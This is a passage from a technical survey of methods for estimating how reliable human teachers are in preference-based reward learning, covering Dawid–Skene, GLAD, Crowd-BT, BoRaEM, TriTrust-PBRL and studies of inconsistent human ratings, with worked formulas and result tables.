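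A simple variation is to show the same two items in the opposite order. The size of the reward gap stays the same, and the teacher may be less likely to recognise the query. Swapping the order also helps detect a teacher who always clicks on the first item, since he will contradict himself on every swapped repeat despite agreeing with himself on every ordinary one.

### Similar queries

Daniels-Koch and Freedman proposed comparing a teacher's answers to *similar* queries, which avoids the memory problem and can use answers that the developer has already collected. They didn't specify a procedure, but a basic one would have four steps:

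1. Choose a measure of how similar two queries are.
2. For each query, find the teacher's answers to the most similar other queries.
3. Count how often the answers match, giving closer neighbours more weight.
4. Average the result over all queries to get one score, or over each region of queries to get a rough β-function.

Vembu and Zilles (2016), in *Interactive Learning from Multiple Noisy Labels*, describe a method of this kind for ordinary classification, where annotators label single items +1 or −1. It uses a kernel, a function that measures similarity. Here it gives each pair of items i and j a number k_ij between −1 (opposite) and 1 (alike). If y_i and y_j are one annotator's labels for the two items, the product y_i·y_j is 1 when the labels match and −1 when they differ. The method picks a score z between 0 and 1 for each of L annotators so as to minimise

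Σ_i Σ_j ( k_ij − (1/L)·Σ z·y_i·y_j )²

where the inner sum runs over the annotators. An annotator scores well if her labels match on similar items and differ on dissimilar ones. With only one annotator, the best z is simply the average of k_ij·y_i·y_j over all pairs, counting each item's pair with itself.

As an example, take four items. The first two are alike (k = 1), the last two are alike, and the two groups are opposites (k = −1). Scoring four annotators one at a time gives:

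| Labels for the four items | Score |
| --- | --- |
| +1, +1, −1, −1 | 1 |
| +1, +1, −1, +1 | 0.25 |
| +1, −1, +1, −1 | 0 |
| −1, −1, +1, +1 | 1 |

The first and last annotators disagree about every item but get the same score, because reversing all of someone's labels leaves every product unchanged. Vembu and Zilles then estimate each item's correct label with a vote weighted by these scores, so a fully reversed annotator would cancel out a perfect one.

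To use the method for preferences, we can treat each query as an item and the teacher's choice as its label. If d is the difference between the features of a query's two behaviours, the similarity of two queries can be the dot product of their d vectors, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Swapping the two behaviours in a query reverses both d and the label, so it doesn't affect the score.

Vembu and Zilles describe this score in an appendix but didn't test it. They tested a related idea, giving less weight to items on which annotators disagreed. With the best setting, this improved a classifier on 88 of 100 synthetic datasets. But they had programmed the simulated annotators to disagree most on items near the boundary between the two classes, and they leave open whether real annotators do this.

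### How near is near enough

Widening the neighbourhood provides more answers to compare, but also includes queries whose correct answers differ. Suppose an expert with β = 3 answers one query with a reward gap of 1 and a neighbouring query with a gap of −1/3. She picks the first item 95% of the time on the first query and 27% of the time on the second, so her answers match only 29% of the time, compared with 50% for a guesser. The expert therefore scores below the guesser when the neighbourhood is too wide, because she notices where the better option changes.

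If queries must be very similar to be compared, there may be none left to compare. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* looked for similar prompts in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. It measured similarity with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers that a program can compare. Setting the minimum similarity at 0.60 gave 3,000 cases in which one person had rated two similar prompts. Raising it to 0.70 left 673 cases, and raising it to 0.80 left none.

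Those 673 cases came from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that in four of the pairs, the two prompts deserved different ratings. In one of these pairs, the first prompt concerned how a school records students' grades, and the second, what personal details it keeps about them. The texts are similar, but the second request is more invasive. An algorithm that assumes similar prompts should get the same rating would have treated careful raters as inconsistent on these four pairs.

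The similarity measure therefore needs to reflect what matters for the reward, but developers rely on teachers because they don't fully know what matters. Suppose two medical queries are identical except that one patient takes a blood thinner. If the similarity measure gives this detail little weight, a doctor who changes her answer because of it will look less reliable than a layperson who overlooks it. A similarity measure taken from the reward model may also give the same details too little weight, since that model has learned from the same teachers.

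Vembu and Zilles also suggest estimating a separate neighbourhood radius for each annotator. In their model, an annotator labels an item according to the true labels of all items within that radius, which is smaller for experts. A weak annotator therefore confuses items that an expert can tell apart. The algorithm first estimates the true labels, then picks the radius that best reproduces the annotator's labels. The idea is appealing, but it too appears only in the appendix, and it still requires a trusted measure of distance.

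### Several teachers on the same queries

Asking several teachers the same queries avoids the need for a similarity measure. If the teachers' errors are independent, the rates at which they agree determine their accuracies, with one ambiguity. Replacing every teacher's accuracy p with 1 − p would give the same agreement rates.

Write s = 2p − 1 for a teacher's advantage over chance, so that a guesser has s = 0 and a perfect teacher has s = 1. If teachers 1 and 2 agree on a share A of queries, then

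2A − 1 = s₁·s₂

Suppose that teachers 1 and 2 agree 74% of the time, 1 and 3 agree 58% of the time, and 2 and 3 agree 56% of the time. The three products are then

- s₁·s₂ = 0.48
- s₁·s₃ = 0.16
- s₂·s₃ = 0.12

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives s₁² = 0.64. If the teachers beat chance, then s₁ = 0.8, s₂ = 0.6 and s₃ = 0.2, so their accuracies are 90%, 80% and 60%. Because of the sign ambiguity, the same agreement rates would also fit accuracies of 10%, 20% and 40%.

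Unlike self-agreement, this method can detect a teacher whose mistakes are consistent, as long as the other teachers don't share them. But it needs a lot of data when one of the teachers is weak. With 100 shared queries, the standard error of the 56% figure is about 5 points. If that figure came out at 61%, the first teacher's estimated accuracy would fall from 90% to 80%. If it came out at 51%, the estimate would be an impossible 148%. Adding teachers helps because there are then more groups of three to average over.

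Differences in difficulty between queries also cause errors in the estimates. Suppose three teachers are always right on the easy half of the queries and guess on the hard half. Their true accuracy is 75%. Each pair agrees 75% of the time, which the formula converts into an accuracy of 85%. The estimate is too high because the formula assumes the teachers' mistakes are independent, when they all fall on the same hard queries.

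### Dawid–Skene and GLAD

The three-teacher calculation needs every pair of teachers to share many queries. A method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 can handle a patchier set of answers. *Toward a Robust Crowd-labeling Framework using Expert Evaluation and Pairwise Comparison* (2016) credits them as the first to use the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm to estimate the right labels and the labellers' expertise together. For preference queries, it works like this:

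1. Take the majority's choice on each query as a provisional answer.
2. Compare each teacher's choices with the provisional answers to estimate that teacher's error rates.
3. Recompute the probability of each answer, giving more weight to teachers with low error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Take the three teachers with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 60%. On one query, the first chooses A and the other two choose B. If A and B were equally likely to be better beforehand, the odds in favour of A are

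(0.9/0.1) ÷ [(0.8/0.2) × (0.6/0.4)] = 1.5

so A has a 60% chance of being better even though the majority chose B. Over many queries, majority voting among these three would be right 87.6% of the time, which is worse than asking only the first teacher.

Dawid and Skene modelled each labeller with a confusion matrix, a table of the probability of each possible answer given each correct answer. For preference queries, it has one row for cases where the first item is better and one for cases where the second is. A teacher who is right 95% of the time in the first row and 65% in the second tends to favour the first item, which a single accuracy of 80% would hide. The matrix doesn't account for query difficulty, so an expert who happens to get hard queries may look like a novice.

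Whitehill and colleagues addressed this in 2009 with GLAD, the Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties. Zhao, Zhang and Sukthankar (2018), who use GLAD in *An Active Learning Approach for Jointly Estimating Worker Performance and Annotation Reliability*, give its formula for a two-way choice:

P(right answer) = σ( ability × easiness )

Ability can be any number, including a negative one, and easiness is always positive. An EM algorithm alternates between estimating the right answers and adjusting the abilities and easiness values to fit them.

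This formula is the Bradley–Terry model with ability in place of β and easiness in place of the size of the reward gap. GLAD can separate the two only because several teachers answer the same query. If they disagree, the query was probably hard, and a wrong answer counts less against a teacher. But GLAD has no reward function that connects one query to another, so it must estimate each query's easiness from the answers to that query alone. A reward model can estimate the gap even for a pair that only one person, or nobody, has judged.

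In the simulation by Zhao and colleagues, eight good workers and sixteen bad ones labelled 500 easy tasks and 250 hard ones. Both kinds were always right on easy tasks, but on hard tasks the good workers were right 95% of the time and the bad ones 54%. Only the hard tasks therefore give evidence of skill, and a bad worker who received only easy ones would look perfect. In a simulation in *OpinionRank* (2021), where every labeller was likewise perfect on easy images, GLAD's error rate was 4.5%, compared with 11.2% for majority voting. *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) trained classifiers on labels from simulated workers of varying expertise and found that both Dawid–Skene and GLAD led to fewer test errors than majority voting.

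GLAD still gives each teacher only one ability parameter, so it can't represent someone who is expert in one domain and guesses in another unless the developer fits it to each domain separately. *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) notes that GLAD also drops the confusion matrix, so it can't detect a habit of favouring the first item. Both methods assume that each query has a single right answer. *Latent Distribution Assumption for Unbiased and Consistent Consensus Modelling* (2019) describes a variant of GLAD without this assumption. Each worker forms a subjective answer, drawn at random from the range of opinion on that item, then reports it with some error, so the model allows for differences in taste as well as skill.

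### When teachers share a mistake

All of these methods treat agreement as evidence of accuracy, so they fail when teachers agree for a bad reason. Suppose that three teachers always pick the longer response, which is better 60% of the time. A fourth judges the content and is right 90% of the time, whichever response is longer. The first three agree with one another on every query. The fourth agrees with each of them on

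0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58%

of queries. The formula for three teachers then gives the length-followers an accuracy of 100% and the careful teacher 58%. Weighting the votes by these estimates would give the only good teacher almost no influence, and collecting more answers would only make the wrong estimates more precise.

EM has the same problem because it starts from the majority's choices, so it treats a shared mistake as correct from the first step. *Toward a Robust Crowd-labeling Framework using Expert Evaluation and Pairwise Comparison* describes a variant of GLAD that can partly remedy this, in which the developer gives some known answers a very high prior probability. In the example, a few gold questions on which the *shorter* response is clearly better would reveal the mistake. But the developer has to suspect the mistake first, because gold questions on which the longer response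 is better would make the teachers who choose by length look even more reliable.

### Crowds in reinforcement learning

*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) applies this approach to preference-based reinforcement learning. Every teacher in a crowd labels every query, and the algorithm combines each query's labels into one before training the reward model. It uses the Spectral Meta-Learner, which extends the three-teacher calculation to larger groups. The algorithm computes how each teacher's labels vary with every other teacher's and puts the results in a covariance matrix. If errors are independent, the entries for different teachers are proportional to products such as s₁·s₂. The matrix's lead eigenvector contains one number per teacher. These numbers rank the teachers by estimated reliability and serve as their weights in a vote.

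Chhan and colleagues simulated teachers with β between 0.1 and 10, slight short-sightedness and accidental mistakes on up to 20% of queries. Most teachers had error rates between 15% and 40%. For a simulated walking task, the researchers drew 100 random crowds each of 7, 11 and 15 teachers. The weighted vote had fewer errors than majority voting in about 90% of the crowds and nearly always beat the best individual teacher. Its advantage over majority voting was usually less than 4 percentage points and was largest when the teachers differed most in accuracy.

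The researchers then trained agents on three movement tasks with two crowds of 15. They chose the first crowd because its weighted vote was about 4 points more accurate than its majority vote, and the second because the two votes were about equally accurate. With the first crowd, agents trained on the weighted vote did better on all three tasks, and on two of them came close to agents trained on perfect labels. The agents differed much less with the second crowd. The averages exclude the best two and worst two of ten runs. This is reasonable evidence that better labels lead to better agents, but it doesn't show how often a crowd will resemble the first one.

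Having everyone label every query is expensive, because a crowd of 15 gives 15 answers to one query. Most projects would rather spread those answers over 15 queries, as Stiennon and colleagues did. Chhan and colleagues compare the weighted vote with other ways of labelling the same queries, but not with collecting the same number of answers across more queries.

They also tested whether the weights could reveal a minority with different goals. In a simulated hopping task, 11 teachers preferred fast forward movement and 4 preferred high jumps. After 25,000 steps of training, the agent wasn't yet good at both, and clips that did well on one goal tended to do slightly worse on the other. The weights of the two groups fell on opposite sides of zero, or close to it. In a crowd of 150, split 110 to 40, a clustering program found the two groups without being given the number of groups. Combining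 the labels within each group gave an error rate of about 1% for the minority and zero for the majority.

After 100,000 steps, the same method found only one group. By then the agent's better clips were better on both goals, so the two kinds of teacher gave the same answers. To find a minority, a developer therefore has to ask about behaviours on which the minority's goal conflicts with the majority's. Even at 25,000 steps, the weights don't show why the teachers split. A teacher who wants high jumps and one who often confuses left with right can both end up with a weight near or below zero.

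Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodgríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, estimate reliability during training, from simpler feedback. The agent already receives an ordinary reward, and teachers add to it by marking single actions right or wrong. In the algorithm they build on, a teacher whose marks are correct with probability C multiplies the odds of an action by

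( C / (1 − C) )^Δ

where Δ is the number of "right" marks minus the number of "wrong" ones. With Δ = 2, a teacher with C = 0.9 multiplies the odds by 81 and one with C = 0.6 multiplies them by 2.25. A teacher with C = 0.3 multiplies them by 0.18, so that teacher's approval counts *against* an action.

The original algorithm needed to know C in advance. Erskine and colleagues instead keep a probability distribution over each teacher's C and another over which action is best in each situation, and update the two in turn. The policy the agent has learned from the ordinary reward serves as the starting guess about the best action. This gives the algorithm some evidence about who is right that doesn't come from the teachers. Methods based only on preferences lack this evidence.

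In a small Pac-Man-like game, an agent that assumed C was 0.8 got the best results of all when that was correct, but did badly when the true value was 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2. An agent that estimated C did well at every value.

The researchers also had the agent choose which actions to ask about, picking those where it was least certain that the action was the best available. Four simulated teachers, with C values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, gave the feedback. In a simulator of type 1 diabetes, the agent had to keep blood glucose within a healthy range for three virtual patients:

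| Virtual patient | No feedback | Feedback on random actions | Feedback on uncertain actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Child | 36.7% of time in range | 49.5% | 54.4% |
| Adolescent | 45.7% | 69.6% | 75.6% |
| Adult | 60.6% | 80.4% | 88.6% |

Most of the improvement came from having feedback at all, and choosing which actions to ask about added another 5 to 8 points. In Taxi, a simple driving game with many good routes, this choice made almost no difference. These comparisons measure the value of asking about uncertain actions, so the evidence for estimating reliability comes from the Pac-Man-like game. The method stores a separate value for every situation and action, which Erskine and colleagues acknowledge won't scale to more complex tasks.

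### How inconsistent real people are

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* provides evidence from real people, who rated single items on a 100-point scale instead of comparing pairs. The paper counts two ratings as inconsistent if they differ by at least 15 points. In PRISM, a dataset of rated chatbot conversations, when the same person rated two nearly identical exchanges, the ratings were inconsistent in 136 of 683 pairs (20%). A robustness check with a much wider pool of pairs gives 55%, so the rate depends heavily on which pairs are included.

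PluriHarms classified three of its seven pairs of similar prompts as equivalent requests in different words. People's two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. The least consistent pair asked for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 24% of people rated the two requests more than 30 points apart. One person rated the first request 100 and the second 0. The average ratings were 80 and 65. Random carelessness would have left the averages about equal, so people were probably responding to the wording. The paper treats this as a bias caused by surface features, but some raters may have thought that the first request, which mentions ignoring alarms, really was more dangerous.

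To find out what causes inconsistency, the researchers examined 44 cases in PRISM in which someone had given the same reply from the same model ratings at least 15 points apart. They sorted the cases by reading them:

- In 25 cases, they concluded that the person had no real preference. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.
- In 14 cases, they thought that the person had formed a judgment on the spot, and that different considerations had come to mind each time. A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.
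- In 4 cases, the person seemed confused or inattentive. A chatbot that merely repeated the user's message got 91 and 50.
- In the last case, the person seemed to have a real but unsettled view.

On this reading, unformed preferences explain far more of the inconsistency than confusion does, but the reading is open to doubt. All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, went into the first group, but the researchers had reasoned that nobody could have a real preference about such content, so the pattern partly reflects their own rule. A person who moves a slider carelessly because a greeting seems unimportant would produce the same ratings. The researchers note that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, which suggests that carelessness isn't the whole explanation. They also acknowledge that they can't observe what anyone was thinking. Since they selected only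 inconsistent cases, the counts don't show how common unformed preferences are overall.

The paper's best-known result, on filtering out inconsistent people, uses a different measure of consistency that doesn't involve repeats. For each person and each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, the researchers divided the variance of the person's ratings within the theme by the variance expected from random groups of that person's ratings. They then split people at the median of this ratio. The more consistent half rated prompts as more harmful, by 13.2 points on average. The abstract describes this gap between the halves as the shift caused by filtering, but removing the less consistent half would move the overall average by about half as much.

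The paper also reports a simulation that repeatedly drew five people per prompt. For 18.6% of prompts, filtering changed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. According to the appendix, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when the researchers drew only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The verdict can therefore depend on who remains in the pool, but these results don't establish that the filtered verdicts are better.

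A low ratio isn't a sign of skill either. Suppose a theme contains five prompts that range from harmless to dangerous. If someone rates all of them 90, their ratings have no variance within the theme and look perfectly consistent. Someone who rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 in the right order looks much less consistent, even though only the second person has noticed the differences. The ratio would measure reliability only if all the prompts in a theme deserved similar ratings, so grouping prompts into themes raises the same problem as choosing a similarity measure.

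The researchers also found that demographic, political and psychological characteristics explained almost none of the variation in the ratio. In their statistical model for PluriHarms, differences between themes accounted for about half of the remaining variance and lasting differences between people for about 11%. Some of the difference between themes must come from how varied their prompts are. Still, a single consistency score per person would leave out most of what the ratio measures. The paper leaves open whether filtering or weighting people by such scores would improve a trained reward model.

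## Training a model of expertise together with the reward model

Daniels-Koch and Freedman's second proposal is to learn the teachers' expertise and the reward together. Methods such as Dawid–Skene first estimate each teacher's reliability, then use the estimates to produce cleaner labels for training a reward model. Joint training skips this cleaning step and instead includes an unknown expertise value for each teacher in the choice model, fitting these values and the reward together to predict the recorded choices as well as possible.

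Training the two models together lets the algorithm compare teachers who never answered the same query, so each query needs only one answer. If one teacher's answers show that smooth walking earns a high reward, the algorithm can use that to check another teacher's answers about different clips. The drawback is that the algorithm judges the teachers by a reward it learned from those same teachers.

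The simplest versions rank a fixed list of items and give each teacher a single number for expertise. Later versions replace the list with a neural reward model or let expertise vary with the query.

### Two ways to put a teacher into the formula

Chen, Bennett and colleagues introduced Crowd-BT in 2013 and tested it on reading passages that crowdworkers had compared for difficulty. Each item has its own reward, and each worker has a probability q of reporting the answer that the Bradley–Terry model generates. The rest of the time, the worker reports the opposite:

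P(first preferred) = q·σ(Δr) + (1 − q)·σ(−Δr)

A worker with q = 1 follows the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, one with q = ½ chooses at random, and one with q = 0 follows the model with its preferences reversed.

The alternative is to multiply the reward gap by β, as in the earlier sections. Jin, Xu and colleagues studied this model in 2020, along with a close relative based on the work of the psychologist Louis Thurstone. In the Thurstone version, a teacher perceives each item's reward with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1/β, and picks the item that seems better. The difference between two such errors has a standard deviation of √2/β, so

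P(first preferred) = Φ( β·Δr / √2 )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With β = 1 and a gap of 1, this gives 76%, compared with 73% for the logistic formula. The choice between these two curves rarely matters much.

It matters more whether expertise is a chance of reversal or a multiplier. This table compares two teachers who are equally accurate when the gap is 1:

| Reward gap | Crowd-BT with q = 0.8 | Multiplier with β = 0.57 |
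| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 57% | 57% |
| 1 | 64% | 64% |
| 3 | 77% | 85% |
| 6 | 80% | 97% |

The Crowd-BT worker gets one query in five wrong however obvious the answer is, like the benchmark's scripted Mistake teacher, so Crowd-BT is the better model of carelessness. The multiplier suits limited skill better, because the teacher it describes errs mainly on close calls.

The models also differ in what a single teacher's choices can reveal. Suppose a teacher prefers A to B 64% of the time and B to C 64% of the time. If the teacher is described by a multiplier β, they must prefer A to C 76% of the time, whatever β is. Crowd-BT with q = 0.8 and reward gaps of 1 gives the same 64% for the first two pairs but predicts 73% for A over C. One teacher's choice rates can therefore determine q in principle, although q and 1 − q fit equally well if the rewards are also reversed. But the evidence for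 q comes entirely from the assumed shape of the curve relating reward gaps to choice probabilities, and distinguishing 73% from 76% by two standard errors would take more than 2,000 answers on each of the three pairs.

Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, use a formula in which an unreliable rater guesses instead of reporting the opposite. Their method is called BBQ. With probability q the rater judges the items, and otherwise the rater tosses a coin:

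P(first preferred) = q·σ(Δr) + (1 − q)·½

A random guess is right half the time, so a rater who guesses on 40% of queries has the same choice probabilities as a Crowd-BT worker who reverses 20% of answers. BBQ is therefore equivalent to Crowd-BT restricted to workers who are at least as accurate as random guessing.

BBQ uses an EM algorithm that estimates, for each answer, the probability that the rater was judging and not guessing. If y is the current predicted probability of the rater's choice, this probability is

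q·y / ( q·y + (1 − q)·½ )

For a rater with q = 0.6, an answer that the current rewards predict with 90% probability gets a weight of 0.73, while one predicted with 10% probability gets 0.23. The update raises q for raters whose answers have high weights. This works well for discounting random clicks, but it also discounts correct answers that contradict a wrong ranking by the current rewards.

Aczel and colleagues tested BBQ on judgments of compressed images, including some by unscreened raters. The options included the original image, which should have ranked first. BBQ ranked it first, but a standard Bayesian Bradley–Terry model and Google's implementation of Crowd-BT did not. On the other real datasets, the three methods agreed about the best item. The image test is a useful check with real raters, though it depends on the position of a single item.

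In Factor-BT, which Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues proposed in 2019, a worker who isn't judging the items chooses based on irrelevant features, such as the items' position on the screen, rather than at random. The developer has to list those features in advance.

### An EM algorithm for the multiplier

Shejole and colleagues fit the multiplier model with an algorithm called BoRaEM. The logistic formula gives no simple equation for the best β or the best rewards, so they introduce one auxiliary variable per comparison, drawn from a Pólya–Gamma distribution. Given the values of these variables, the log-likelihood is quadratic in the rewards when β is fixed and quadratic in β when the rewards are fixed, so each step has an exact solution.

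Write d for the estimated reward of the item that a worker chose minus that of the item the worker rejected. The algorithm works as follows:

1. For each comparison, compute η = β·d from the current estimates.
2. Replace the auxiliary variable with its expected value, κ = tanh(η/2) / (2η), or ¼ if η is zero.
3. Hold the rewards fixed and set each worker's β to Σd / (2·Σκd²), where the sums run over that worker's comparisons.
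4. Hold every β fixed, solve a set of linear equations for the rewards, and shift them so that they sum to zero.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the estimates settle, then go back to step 1.

Suppose a worker made four comparisons, each with an estimated gap of 2, and chose the better item in three of them. The values of d are 2, 2, 2 and −2, which sum to 4. Starting from κ = ¼, step 3 gives β = 4 / (2 × 16 × ¼) = 0.5. If the rewards stay the same, further rounds give 0.54 and 0.548, approaching 0.549. A teacher with β = 0.549 picks the better item 75% of the time when the gap is 2, which matches the worker's record. With three wrong answers and one right, the sum would be −4 and β would become negative.

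Within each round, the algorithm improves β and the rewards one at a time, holding the other fixed, so the best values for that round could still be hard to find. The unknowns can be arranged in a table with a row for each worker, a column for each item, and β times the reward in each cell. All the rows are multiples of one another, and each comparison gives information about the difference between two cells in one row. Shejole and colleagues use results about recovering such tables to prove that, with enough comparisons, the solution in each round is close to the best one for that round. The EM algorithm may still settle on estimates that aren't the best overall.

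The proof requires a number of comparisons proportional to the number of cells in the table. The larger of the two real datasets has about 37 million cells but only 250,000 comparisons, so the guarantee offers little assurance there, and the experiments are better evidence.

The simulations drew each worker's β evenly between −1 and 1, so about half the workers were reversed and pooled answers would mostly cancel out. With 100 items and 500 workers, methods that ignored worker differences performed poorly even with 100,000 comparisons. BoRaEM, Crowd-BT and the logistic model of Jin and colleagues did much better, and BoRaEM did better than Crowd-BT with fewer than 4,000 comparisons. Without the reversed workers, the simpler methods came much closer. Modelling expertise still helped when data was plentiful, but it did slightly worse than the simpler methods when data was sparse, because the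 extra parameters are hard to estimate from a few answers each.

The real datasets contain facts that the workers' answers can be checked against. In one, 4,091 workers compared pairs of faces and picked the older person. In the other, 624 workers compared reading passages by difficulty. The scores are the percentages of pairs that each method put in the right order:

| Method | Faces | Passages |
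| --- | --- | --- |
| Bradley–Terry, pooled | 79.01% | 68.04% |
| Crowd-BT | 79.17% | 70.02% |
| Thurstone model with a multiplier | 79.17% | 69.30% |
| Logistic model with a multiplier | 79.20% | 69.53% |
| BoRaEM | 79.21% | 69.59% |

On the faces dataset, modelling expertise gained at most 0.2 points. The people who collected that dataset had already removed workers who failed gold questions with large age gaps, which probably left less for the models to correct. On passages, the gain was up to 2 points, and Crowd-BT did better than the multiplier models. Neither way of representing expertise was clearly better on real data.

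The models became more useful when Shejole and colleagues added fake workers to the face data. These workers clicked at random, always favoured one side of the screen, or gave reversed answers. As their share rose to 44%, the pooled model's ranking got much worse, while the three multiplier models held up best. BoRaEM took under 7 seconds on the original face data, compared with 83 seconds for the logistic model of Jin and colleagues and 138 for Crowd-BT.

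*Relatively Rational* learns the values of actions and the trainers' relative rationality together, then uses those values as rewards for an agent. The paper reports better results than assuming that all trainers are equally rational. An earlier algorithm by Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodriguez (2021) also learned from several trainers' advice about actions. According to Hosseini and colleagues, it estimated each trainer's consistency during learning and could make use of trainers who were systematically wrong. Neither approach learned a neural reward from comparisons of whole clips.

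### A neural reward with one signed number per teacher

Learning a separate reward for each item won't work for a robot, because almost every query shows new clips, so the reward model has to predict rewards for behaviour that nobody has judged. Hosseini and colleagues built TriTrust-PBRL (TTP) for this case. It uses PEBBLE to train the agent and changes only how the reward model learns from the teachers' answers.

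TTP gives each teacher k a trust value α_k, which is its estimate of β_k. The predicted probability that the teacher prefers the first clip is σ(α_k·Δr), where Δr now comes from the neural network. Training adjusts trust by gradient descent, which means moving it a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. For one answer, the gradient is

( σ(α_k·Δr) − y ) · Δr

where y is 1 if the teacher chose the first clip and 0 otherwise. A negative gradient raises trust and a positive one lowers it.

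Take a teacher with a current trust of 0.5 and a query on which the reward model puts the first clip ahead by 2. The predicted probability of choosing the first clip is σ(1), or 73%. The average push on trust depends on how often the teacher really chooses it:

| Teacher chooses the first clip | Average push on trust |
| --- | --- |
| 90% of the time | +0.34 |
| 73% | 0 |
| 50% | −0.46 |
| 10% | −1.26 |

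Trust in a teacher rises while the teacher agrees with the reward model more often than predicted, and stops rising when the predicted rate of agreement matches the actual rate. If a teacher guesses, trust shrinks towards zero, where the average update is also zero. If a teacher gives reversed answers, trust falls below zero. The teacher's choice of the first clip then counts as evidence for the second, so the reversed answers help to train the reward model.

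Using the raw trust values caused several problems, which Hosseini and colleagues fixed with changes to the training procedure.

The first change rescales the trust values. Each answer's effect on the reward model is proportional to the teacher's trust, which starts at 0.01, so without rescaling the reward model would barely learn at first. Later, a consistent teacher's trust could grow without limit, and a few of that teacher's mistakes could dominate training. TTP therefore passes each trust value through tanh, which keeps it between −1 and 1, and divides the result by the largest absolute value among the teachers. For example, raw values of 2, 1.5, 0.1 and −2 become 1, 0.94, 0.10 and −1. The raw values all start equal, so every teacher's rescaled trust starts at 1 and training begins as ordinary pooling.

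Rescaling alone leaves guessers with too much influence while their trust is still falling. TTP therefore also multiplies each teacher's contribution to the reward model's loss by a confidence weight, which is the teacher's absolute trust divided by the average absolute trust, both measured after tanh. In the example, the weights are about 1.3, 1.2, 0.14 and 1.3. Trust now affects the reward twice, inside the logistic function and through the weight, so a teacher whose trust is a tenth of the maximum has about a hundredth of the influence for the same prediction error. The reversed teacher keeps full influence because the weight ignores the sign of the trust.

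The weight creates a new problem. It depends on trust, so training could reduce the reward model's loss by giving less weight to teachers whose answers are hard to predict, even if the reward model is at fault. TTP prevents this by splitting the loss in two:

1. The reward loss uses the confidence weights and treats all trust values as constants, so it changes only the reward model.
2. The trust loss has no confidence weights and treats the reward gaps as constants, so it changes only the trust values.

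Both updates happen at every training step. The reward model therefore learns from each teacher in proportion to the square of that teacher's trust, but the weights cannot distort the trust estimates.

### Why the reward starts at zero

The algorithm measures teachers against the current reward model, which may be wrong. Suppose the first clip is better, but the model's random starting values put the second clip ahead by 2. A good teacher who chooses the first clip 90% of the time will disagree with the model just as often. If her trust is 0.5, the average push on it is −1.26, the same as for the reversed teacher in the table. If her trust becomes negative, the algorithm will treat her correct choices as support for the second clip, and further answers will reinforce the original mistake.

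TTP avoids this by initializing the last layer of the reward network to zero, so that all clips start with the same predicted reward. The gradient for trust contains Δr as a factor, so trust doesn't change at first. The reward model does learn, and because every teacher has equal weight, it moves in the direction most answers support. By the time the reward gaps are large enough to affect trust, the model should already rank the clips roughly correctly, provided that most informative answers were right.

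Hosseini and colleagues call the last condition a reliable majority. As discussed earlier, choices alone cannot distinguish a reward and a set of teachers from the same reward and teachers with the signs of both the reward and the expertise flipped. Starting at zero in effect lets the teachers vote on the sign.

In the researchers' main simulations, it was enough to count the teachers on each side, because every informative teacher had a β of 1 or −1. When the β values differ in size, their sizes matter too. On a given pair, an answer's average effect on a reward model that starts at zero is proportional to p − ½, where p is the chance that the teacher is right. Four weak teachers who are each right 60% of the time have a combined effect of 4 × 0.10 = 0.40. One reversed teacher who is right only 5% of the time has an effect of −0.45, which outweighs theirs.

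### What TTP achieved with simulated teachers

Hosseini and colleagues first tested TTP without an agent, on 500 artificial trajectories with known rewards. Each of four simulated teachers labelled 256 pairs that no other teacher saw. The researchers counted a run as successful if the learned reward had a correlation above 0.5 with the true one, and did 200 runs for each mixture:

| Teachers | Reward starts at zero | Reward starts with large random gaps |
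| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 reliable, 1 guessing | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

Starting at zero always follows the majority, even when the majority is wrong. The 62.5% is not a reason to prefer the random start, because a developer who knew that most teachers were reversed could flip all the labels instead.

The random start in this table was unusually large. When the researchers varied its size, success stayed at 92% or higher for every mixture with a reliable majority, as long as the typical starting gap was at most 0.5, which they describe as roughly what an ordinary network would have. An ordinary start would therefore usually have worked in these tests, and starting at exactly zero is a safeguard against a bad start.

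They then tried all 66 possible mixtures of ten teachers. When reliable teachers outnumbered reversed ones, TTP recovered the right reward about 99% of the time. With equal numbers, it did no better than chance. Guessers had much less effect, though having many of them made the outcome less certain when the other two groups were nearly equal in size.

TTP also gave sensible trust values to teachers with milder faults. Teachers with β values of −0.5 and −0.25 got negative trust values, but closer to zero than a fully reversed teacher's. A teacher who gave reversed answers half the time got a trust value near zero, since such answers carry no more information than guesses. A teacher who did so a quarter of the time got a slightly positive value. However, the reliable teachers all had β = 1, so the tests show that TTP can separate good teachers from those who guess or give reversed answers,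 but not how accurately it can tell an expert from a competent novice.

In the robot experiments, four simulated teachers again labelled separate pairs. The researchers compared TTP with ordinary PEBBLE and with RIME and MCP, two methods that handle suspicious labels individually, without considering who gave them. In Sweep-Into, where a robot arm has to push an object into a hole, an agent trained on the true reward succeeded every time. With one reversed teacher out of four, TTP succeeded about 85% of the time, RIME about half as often, and PEBBLE and MCP almost never. On a running task with the same mixture of teachers, TTP scored about 800 and RIME, the next best, scored 570.

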